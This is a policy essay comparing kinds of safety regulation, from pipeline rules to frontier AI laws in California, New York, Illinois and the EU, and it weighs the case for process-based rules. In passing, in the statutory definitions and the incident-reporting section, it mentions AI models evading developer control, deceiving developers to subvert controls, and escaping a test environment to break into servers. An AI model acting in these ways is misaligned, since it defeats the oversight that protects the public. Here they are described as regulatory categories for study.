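# Rare catastrophes, regulators' limited knowledge and the case for process-based AI rules

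## Four kinds of safety rule

Safety regulation consists of binding commands that governments give to companies whose work can seriously harm people or property. Pipeline operators, chemical manufacturers and offshore drillers have worked under such commands for decades, and developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have recently begun to. Many of the AI laws require a developer to plan for, assess, document and manage the risks of its models, but leave most of the measures to the developer. Such rules are process-based. Scholars of regulation more often call them management-based, and have long argued about when they work. The alternatives are easiest to see in an older industry, where regulators have written several different rules against the same hazard.

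### One pipeline, four rules

The United States had about 2.9 million miles of oil and gas pipeline in 2014. Most reported failures are slow leaks, but a rupture can kill. In 2010 a gas transmission line broke in San Bruno, California, and the explosion killed 8 people and damaged more than 100 homes. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) recounts the accident. The federal pipeline regulator had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, for the report to compare the kinds of rule that can guard against such accidents. Pipes can fail because the steel corrodes, the operator runs too much pressure through them, or somebody hits them with an excavator.

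One kind of rule requires a specific remedy. Corrosion is well understood, and engineers have a standard remedy for it called cathodic protection, which generally means running a low-voltage electric current through the pipe. In the US, the provision immediately after the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 192.453 General* (2014) requires operators, with some exceptions, to give every pipeline buried or submerged after July 31, 1971 both a protective coating and a cathodic protection system. Inspectors can check compliance by looking for the equipment.

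The code regulates pressure differently. The eCFR's *§ 192.619 Maximum allowable operating pressure* (the eCFR is the code's online edition) prohibits running a steel or plastic line above a maximum set by a prescribed calculation. One way to calculate it is to take the lowest of several values, including the design pressure of the weakest part of the segment. The rule doesn't specify which steel to buy or how thick to make the wall, so an operator who wants to move more gas can build a stronger pipe.

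Excavators are harder to write rules for, because the danger depends on whether the pipeline runs under a wheat field, a suburb or a factory. The regulator therefore requires each operator to write and run a damage-prevention programme for its own pipeline. One operator may put casings around the pipe, while another may patrol the route or spend more on warning the neighbours.

The last option requires the operator to cause no harm, or to pay for the harm it causes, and gives no instructions about the pipe. Every country the National Academies examined has rules of this sort, mainly as legal liability.

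### Means or ends, micro or macro

These four examples fit a two-by-two grid set out in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2018 report. A rule can mandate a means (taking or avoiding a particular action) or an end (achieving or avoiding a particular result). It can also target a single cause of the harm (a micro rule) or direct the firm's attention to the harm as a whole (a macro rule).

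| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install cathodic protection. Usual labels: "prescriptive", "design standard" | Stay under the calculated pressure. Usual label: "performance-based" |
| **Macro** | Run a damage-prevention programme. Usual labels: "management-based", "enforced self-regulation" | Cause no harm, or pay for it. Usual labels: "general duty", "liability" |

A prescriptive rule is a micro-means rule, which orders or forbids a specific action or technology. A process-based rule is a macro-means rule. An outcome-based rule sets a result and lets the firm choose the means. This definition covers the whole right-hand column, although some writers use the term only for the bottom cell. The damage-prevention programme is a slightly imperfect example of a macro-means rule, because it deals only with damage by outsiders and not with everything that can break a pipe. A clearer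 example is offshore drilling, where the US regulator requires each operator to run a safety and environmental management system, in addition to the many specific rules about equipment.

A regulator needs different knowledge for each kind of rule. To require cathodic protection, it must know both what causes the problem and how to prevent it. To cap the pressure, it must know how pressure relates to failure, but it can leave the choice of steel to the operator. It can write a programme requirement while knowing much less about any particular pipeline. The National Academies list this as one advantage of programme requirements, along with their usefulness where outcomes are hard to measure.

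Regulators need the expertise later, when they have to decide whether a firm's plan is any good. US pipeline inspectors were used to checklists, and auditing a management programme takes different skills. The National Academies found that the federal agency was still struggling to hire and keep people with those skills, partly because private companies pay more. Canada's regulator reported that, with its existing staff, one audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

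Liability requires the least of the regulator in advance. Its weakness is that managers may believe an accident won't happen to them, and bankruptcy limits what a company can pay if one does. The National Academies doubted that after-the-fact penalties would be acceptable as the only control on catastrophic harms.

The grid sorts single commands, and real bodies of law contain hundreds of them. Pipeline operators must belong to a "call before you dig" notification system, which is a specific means, and must also write their own damage-prevention programmes. Even a single requirement can fall into more than one column. The eCFR's *§ 192.463 External corrosion control* requires the operator's cathodic protection to reach a stated level, so it combines a command to install a device with a performance test. People who argue for process-based rules are therefore usually arguing about how much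 to rely on them, and seldom propose using nothing else.

### Why "performance-based" misleads

The label "performance-based" causes more confusion than the others because people use it for two of the four kinds of rule. The National Academies recorded both uses when they described the task of their study: standards that mandate an outcome and leave the method open, and requirements that a firm run a management system. The second use is mistaken but understandable, because both kinds of rule let the firm choose its own equipment, and that freedom may look the same to the firm.

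A process-based rule leaves the operator a different kind of freedom than a pressure cap, which allows anything that keeps the pressure below the maximum. Under a process-based rule, the operator must analyze the risks, weigh the possible controls, put the chosen ones in place, write the procedures, train the staff and revise the plan at intervals. It may not skip the analysis and do something else that it considers safer. Such a rule prescribes management activities, so it is prescriptive in the ordinary sense of the word, as the National Academies point out.

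Cary Coglianese, a member of the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, also stressed in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that management rules do not require a firm to show results, such as a lower risk of major accidents. For very rare events, this would be difficult to show anyway. The rules are based on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes disaster less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically", in the words of the National Academies.

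Under a process-based rule, an operator that runs a thorough safety programme and still suffers a rupture may have complied in full, while an operator with no programme is in breach even if it has never had a leak. A performance-based rule would put the first operator in breach and not the second. Calling a process-based rule "performance-based" also makes it more appealing, because that term tends to sound good and "prescriptive" tends to sound bad. The label wrongly implies that the rule guarantees results.

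### Bright-line limits

A bright-line limit is a fixed limit set outside the firm. An inspector can tell whether the firm has breached it without judging how well the firm reasoned. For the pressure cap, for example, the inspector compares the gauge reading with the permitted maximum.

Bright-line limits have no cell of their own in the grid, because a regulator can apply them to different things. The pressure cap specifies an end, whereas a ban on uncoated pipe would specify a means. A regulator can also limit an input, the amount of some resource that a firm uses. For example, a law could forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a given amount of computing power. This would be a micro-means rule, because it would restrict one contributor to the danger without defining the danger itself.

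Rules about ends often lack a clear threshold for compliance. For example, a 2016 US offshore drilling rule requires "adequate centralization" of the well casing, which means keeping the steel tube near the middle of the borehole so that cement can surround it. Somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. The general duty in US workplace law to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards leaves even more to interpretation.

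Regulators can sometimes set a numerical target for the ultimate goal, as they do for fuel economy. US carmakers must reach a specified average across their fleets, and they may do so through lighter cars, smaller engines or a different mix of models. This works because anyone can measure fuel consumption on an ordinary day. Regulators can't measure explosions that have not happened, so if they want a fixed limit to prevent them, they have to set it on something earlier in the chain of causes, as they did with pressure.

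### The same vocabulary applied to AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) They chose "could" because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and they wanted precautions to begin before anyone had confirmed the danger. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first way to identify these models.

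California's legislators used that measure in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

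The 10^26 figure is as precise as any pressure cap, but a developer can legally cross it. Doing so makes the developer subject to the law's duties. For large companies, the central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. Several developers had already published such documents voluntarily.

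Those thresholds differ from a bright-line limit because the developer sets them. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains the duty, refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A pipeline operator can raise its own maximum pressure by building a stronger pipe, but it cannot change the method of calculation. An AI developer can change the threshold itself, provided that it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The threshold still has legal force, because the law obliges the developer to comply with the framework it has published.

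"Catastrophe" also has a statutory meaning in California, and it comes with numbers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
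- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The eight deaths at San Bruno would not have counted as a catastrophe on their own. The threshold is largely a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. Unlike a cap on harm, it determines only which risks developers must address in their frameworks, not how small those risks must be before a model may go on sale.

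Defenders of process-based rules for AI argue that nobody yet understands the hazards well enough to write a sound limit, and that catastrophes are too rare to show where one should lie. They conclude that a regulator does best to make developers, who have most of the expertise, manage the risk and account for how they do it. Critics reply that, because of the same ignorance, outsiders cannot tell a careful process from a careless one with good paperwork, and that this is a reason for someone outside the firm to set some limits.

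## What current AI laws leave to the developer

Five instruments contain most of the formal rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models in the United States and Europe. Three are state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. The other two are the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice, and a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. All five let the developer decide, at least initially, how much risk is acceptable. They differ in how much the developer must explain, who checks the explanation, and what happens if the developer breaks a commitment.

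### Three state laws, nearly one text

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). A California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency to ensure safety. New York and Illinois then adopted most of SB 53's wording. All three laws use the same computing threshold, revenue cutoff for large developers, and definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions.

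AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can apparently use no outside evaluators, since the law requires only that the framework describe its approach to using them.

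The laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules. The office could use its rules to demand fuller reports, but it would find it harder to impose limits on models because the act gives it none to implement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations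 (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois became the first state to require an annual independent audit when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

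Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with the self-reported compliance of earlier laws. The audit is fairly narrow, however. The auditor must verify whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, reports and audits, including whether it followed its own framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a lax threshold.

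### One clause, filled in

The same clause on thresholds appears in all three laws, with no substantive differences. The framework must cover the thresholds that the developer uses to tell whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Suppose that a developer is writing its threshold for biological weapons. The legislature has already supplied the scale of the harm and the route to it, expert-level help with the weapon. The developer has to supply the rest:

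- which abilities count as warning signs, such as designing a pathogen or troubleshooting laboratory work;
- how to measure them, whether by written exam, expert judgement or a trial with volunteers in a laboratory, and how hard the testers try to draw out the model's best performance;
- the result at which the model crosses the threshold;
- how probable a catastrophe must be before the developer treats it as a real possibility;
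- which safeguards follow, and what evidence would show that they work;
- whether the company may release the model anyway.

Current AI laws allow one developer to act as soon as a model helps untrained people complete a standard laboratory procedure, and another to wait until the model outperforms virologists at designing new strains. A model would probably reach the first threshold much earlier. The legislatures came closest to setting a probability when they required the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

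The clause, read literally, may require even less. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the defining of thresholds, so a company could argue that it need only describe its method, without giving a figure. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, which gives officials there a better argument for demanding the figure.

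The laws also leave the decision to release a model to the developer. Its framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when making that decision, but the laws do not require a bad assessment to stop the release. If the developer has promised in its framework not to release a model with a bad assessment, it must keep that promise. A developer that promises only to weigh the risks against the benefits has much more discretion.

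### Europe's acceptance test

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines to include serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The article does not set a maximum level of risk.

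The Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to show compliance, is more detailed. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the signatory normally defines measurable tiers, mainly by what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin. It may proceed with development or release only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

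The American laws have no equivalent of that last step, which matters because it means a signatory can't lawfully treat its own finding of unacceptable risk as one consideration among many. But the signatory still defines the risk tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable. Like California's law, the European clause lets the developer choose the threshold, and it also leaves the developer to supply the reasons.

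The AI Office, part of the European Commission, reads those reasons in the frameworks and model reports that signatories send it. Signatories must also generally bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and it can order a provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It is the only authority under these five instruments with an express power to overrule a developer's decision that a model is safe enough. To do so, it would have to judge the developer's reasoning, since neither the Act nor the Code contains a fixed limit to compare the model with.

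### The White House accord

The accord commits its signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

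The test at each layer is whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it morally binding.

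The accord includes a promise of an external assessment of the controls, which is more outside checking than California or New York requires. But a company that ignored the promise would break no law.

| | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act and Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who defines the risk?** | Legislature | Act, in broad terms; Code names four risks | Accord lists areas; company does the rest |
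| **Who sets the threshold?** | Developer | Developer, giving reasons to the AI Office | Company |
| **Who tests?** | Developer; outsiders as its framework provides | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Company |
| **Who decides whether to proceed?** | Developer | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Company |
| **Who checks?** | State officials; in Illinois, also an annual auditor from 2028 | AI Office | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
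| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### What the laws forbid outright

These instruments contain some fixed prohibitions. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a bright-line limit, because an official can establish a breach by checking the file. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. California and Illinois also forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. These rules help officials find out what is happening inside a company, but they don't limit a model's capabilities.

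Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a much longer list of practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school (with medical and safety exceptions), and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The bans mostly concern the use of AI systems on other people. The manipulation ban could cover a product built on a frontier model, so it overlaps slightly with the Code's fourth risk. Article 5 does not prohibit developers from training or releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon or escape human control.

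Both California and New York came close to a broader prohibition. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the amended act omits it. Such a ban is an outcome-based rule but not a bright-line limit, since a court would have to decide which risks were unreasonable.

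In the accord's one commitment of this type, the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders could sometimes detect a breach without reading the company's risk assessments, if they could establish that the company hadn't intended the intrusion. This commitment is perhaps the closest thing to a red line in the five instruments, but the accord is the only one of the five that nobody can enforce.

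### Penalties and enforcement so far

In the three states, a large developer risks the main penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident on time, or fails to follow its own framework. In Illinois, it also risks the penalty if it fails to have the audit done. The penalty does not apply to releasing a dangerous model, so a developer whose model contributed to a thousand deaths would owe nothing under these provisions if it had met these requirements. Victims might still sue under other laws, which the three acts leave in place.

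A $1 million state penalty is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, at 0.005 percent of that amount. The European ceiling would be 3 percent, or $600 million. State penalties apply per violation and could add up, but only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

These laws have little enforcement record so far. New York's act and the first of Illinois' duties take effect in January 2027, so California is the only one of the three states where a developer could have broken the law before then. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

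The public will also learn about incidents slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries from January 2027 and New York's office from January 2028, while the Illinois agency must publish its first by January 2029. The summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, and the underlying incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

The definition of a critical safety incident will keep some events out of these summaries. Three of its four branches require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the state laws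 would probably not require the developer to report it. A regulator trying to learn about rare disasters would very much want to know about such an incident.

### Washington and the states

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a federal one. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring judged federal legislation unlikely in the near term. Developers that operate nationwide must comply with all three states' laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national compliance standard.

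The Trump administration has tried to weaken state regulation of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

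EY, the consultancy, describes a federal executive order with a review period before release, which none of the three state laws contains. Another order, signed on the same day as the accord, directs the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress codified them unchanged, the law would require the auditors and board committees but still let each company decide what its controls should achieve.

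## The argument for regulating process, premise by premise

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all let a developer set its own thresholds. The argument for regulating in this way is older than any of the models those laws cover. It has four premises:

1. The hazards are too varied and too poorly understood for prescriptive rules.
2. Catastrophic outcomes are too rare, or too hard to measure, for outcome-based rules.
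3. Firms know more than regulators about the hazards and how to control them.
4. Firms that have to plan for the hazards will use this knowledge for public ends.

Therefore, governments should regulate the firm's process.

The first two premises rule out the alternatives, and the third explains why a government might want firms to work out how to manage the risks. But a firm can know a great deal about a hazard and still have little reason to spend money protecting strangers from it. The argument needs premise 4 to address this problem, and premise 4 does not follow from the other three.

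### The original argument, from meat and chemicals

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when a regulator should choose process-based rules. Earlier scholars had described such rules but paid little attention to when they work better than the alternatives.

One of their cases was meat inspection in the United States. Inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that required each plant to analyze its own production line, find the points where it could control contamination, and set and monitor a limit at each one. The plant chooses its own limits, much as an AI developer now chooses its own thresholds.

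Coglianese and Lazer asked which type of rule reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost, including the government's costs of research, monitoring and enforcement. They argued that any type would do if those government costs were zero. In practice, the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome, how similar the firms are to each other, and how much they change over time.

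| | Firms are similar and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome is cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based; the first is usually cheaper | Performance-based |
| **Outcome is expensive to measure** | Technology-based | Management-based |

"Technology-based" here means prescriptive, and "management-based" means process-based. Requiring every firm to install the same technology works when the firms are similar. When they differ, the requirement demands too much of some and too little of others, and it discourages all of them from looking for a better method. A performance standard lets each firm find its own cheapest method, but it only works if the regulator can measure the result. Neither approach suited meat plants, because the plants differed widely and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had left.

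### Too varied to prescribe for

The industries that Coglianese and Lazer studied had many firms. One US rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities. California's heavier AI duties apply to perhaps five to eight companies, so for AI the variety has to come from something other than the number of firms.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) attribute regulators' limited knowledge to the technology itself. They compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife, because its maker can't list everything people will do with it. Models differ in design, people use the same model for different purposes, and each use brings its own problems. A chatbot that invents court cases needs a different remedy from one that contributes to a teenager's self-harm. To prescribe the right design, a regulator would have to foresee problems that regularly surprise the developers.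 Small changes in the training data can also alter how a model behaves.

This argument is convincing for AI in general but less so for catastrophes. Most of the examples are common harms, such as car crashes and bias in hiring software. The state laws list only three routes to a catastrophe, and Europe's Code of Practice names four risks. A regulator could write separate rules for so few hazards if it knew what they should require.

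The stronger version of premise 1 is that nobody yet knows which safety practices work best. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. In one of its examples, developers had mostly tried to prevent misuse by using human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A law that required the older method could have held back the newer one. Unlike variety, this ignorance can shrink, and Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to rely more on specific rules as it does.

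Rapid change also makes it hard to decide whom to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than particular models or uses. (Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, and they think thresholds based on training compute go out of date too easily.

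They also point out that some dangers come from how a company behaves, regardless of its models. It might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later.

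This gives some support to process-based rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities. But their paper is mainly about what should trigger regulation. They take no position on what the law should then require, and consider both lenient and strict duties compatible with their proposal. A legislature could adopt their $1 billion trigger and then ban certain activities outright for companies above it.

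### Too rare to measure

Coglianese and Lazer observed that, for problems like accident prevention, governments often have no clear measure of performance other than whether a disaster occurs. A chemical plant may go decades without an explosion even if it is badly run.

However, their test allows a performance standard if the regulator can measure something closely correlated with the harm. For example, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without putting a detector on the chimney. The rarity of catastrophes is therefore not enough to establish premise 2. There must also be no good proxy for them, such as a test of what a model can do.

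Coglianese and Crum think that performance tests can work for narrow applications. If a restaurant uses a foundation model to take orders, for example, a regulator could define good performance at that job. But if customers start asking the model about life-threatening allergies, the test no longer covers the main danger. Coglianese and Crum also doubt that liability alone is enough, partly because a victim may struggle to prove whether the developer, the data supplier, the company that adapted the model or the user caused the harm.

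Schuett and colleagues would still regulate outcomes. They propose that the law begin with broad principles, for example that developers must ensure that "risks from frontier AI systems are reduced to an acceptable level". This requirement concerns results but sets no numerical limit, and it would belong with the general duties in the National Academies' grid. A developer might comply by adopting a good safety framework. Unlike in California, the regulator could find the developer in breach if the framework was too lax. Before release, the regulator might also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

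Coglianese and Crum are more skeptical of such principles, arguing that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability after the fact. That would be fair if a court applied the principle only after an accident. It seems less apt if a regulator examines each safety case before release and can demand changes, which is closer to what Schuett and colleagues have in mind.

### Who knows more?

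For premise 3, Coglianese and Lazer assumed "for sake of analysis" that a firm can usually find out how to reduce a harm more easily than the government can. The assumption is plausible for a meat plant, whose staff use the equipment every day and know how it tends to fail.

Schuett and colleagues give reasons to think that this premise holds for AI too. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more than a government could, and can give them unrestricted access to the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also observe that the public relies on large developers to find out what the newest systems can do. They admit that this reliance "may be disturbing", but expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even with firm regulation and far more independent testers.

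However, premise 3 is only about relative knowledge. A developer may know much more than the regulator about its model and still not know whether the model could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the regulator has delegated the decision to a developer that is also not well informed.

Researchers also disagree about how much the regulator needs to know. Schuett and colleagues assume that it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify those practices in advance. If so, a regulator with modest expertise can supervise a company that has a lot. Coglianese and Lazer, however, warned that whatever makes it hard for a government to write specific rules may also make it hard to recognise good management.

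Meat inspection supports the pessimistic view. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

An AI regulator would oversee a handful of companies instead of thousands of meat plants, and it could hire outside experts for the hardest questions. This makes the optimistic assumption more plausible for AI than it was for meat. But a smaller workload doesn't help if the experts disagree about what an adequate safety case would contain.

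### Will firms use what they know?

Coglianese and Lazer described the benefits of process-based rules as "just potential", and used a simple model to show when firms would deliver them. In the model, a firm decides whether to study a problem and then whether to act on what it finds. Suppose a study has a 10 percent chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it voluntarily if it costs less than that.

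If the study costs more than the firm expects to gain from it, the firm won't bother. A law that requires only planning may then be enough, because once the firm has to look, it will make any profitable changes it finds. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

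Firms have less reason to look for safety measures that mainly protect other people. Suppose the study also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value to the firm would fall from $100,000 to minus $100,000, before subtracting the cost of the study itself. The firm would then prefer not to do the study, and if it were required to, it would have a reason to hide what it found.

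Coglianese and Lazer thought that firms would usually lack sufficient reason both to plan and to carry out a costly plan. The regulator must then enforce both steps, so it must be able to judge both. They expected that if it couldn't judge the planning, firms would produce the plans that cost them least.

The American state laws enforce a developer's plan whatever its quality, so a developer can avoid penalties by promising less. It may have other reasons to promise more, such as its reputation and its staff's sincere concern, but those reasons would exist without the law.

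Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a similar problem with rules that would apply only to models known to have dangerous properties. Such rules would give developers an incentive not to look for those properties.

The best-known image for process-based AI regulation comes from Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also published in 2025. A guardrail is fixed along a known road, and they argue that AI travels down too many roads, which change too quickly, for a regulator to line them all. A leash lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

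Under their proposal, the company must identify how its system could fail, test the system, document the results, monitor it after release and revise its plan for managing the risks. The regulator decides how strict these requirements are. A system with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring, or the regulator's approval of the company's plan. They suggest that an outside reviewer could perhaps have prevented a self-driving car from killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 by recommending more testing at night.

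The leash metaphor best fits a company that wants to restrain its system. A company that would profit from an earlier release may restrain it less, and both papers acknowledge this. *Regulating Multifunctionality* says that firms are better placed than regulators to understand the risks, "assuming they have the right incentives". In the paper on leashes, Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may just go through the motions without continuing oversight, and conclude that some form of auditing is necessary.

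One of the seven assumptions Schuett and colleagues state is that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, because the market pushes developers to invest too little in safety. They are unsure whether this favours principles or rules, since a company might abuse the discretion that principles allow or exploit the wording of rules.

So the main advocates defend only a conditional version of premise 4, that firms will use their knowledge for public ends if a capable regulator or auditor checks both the plan and what the firm does with it. This version is much more believable, but it requires the public expertise that the argument seemed at first to avoid needing.

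### The best available, or good enough?

People in this debate often conflate the claim that process-based rules are the best available with the claim that they are enough to keep the risk acceptably low. If every other type of rule fails, a weak process-based rule may be the best choice and still leave far too much danger.

The first three premises bear only on the claim that process-based rules are the best option. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules are a strategy to use, "if nowhere else", where the other types are not feasible. Coglianese and Crum go further, calling them arguably the only strategy equipped for the variety of foundation models. Neither conclusion implies that the rules are sufficient. Even the claim that they are best requires premise 4 to be at least partly true, because a plan that changes nothing costs more than having no rule and works no better.

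The argument by elimination is also weaker against combinations. Coglianese and Lazer noted that a regulator can divide a problem into parts and choose a different type of rule for each. The Department of Agriculture did this with meat by adding performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the planning requirement. It considered testing inadequate as the main strategy, because inspectors could take only a limited number of samples, but still useful as a supplement. (A federal appeals court later held that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's authority, since it partly measured contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant.)

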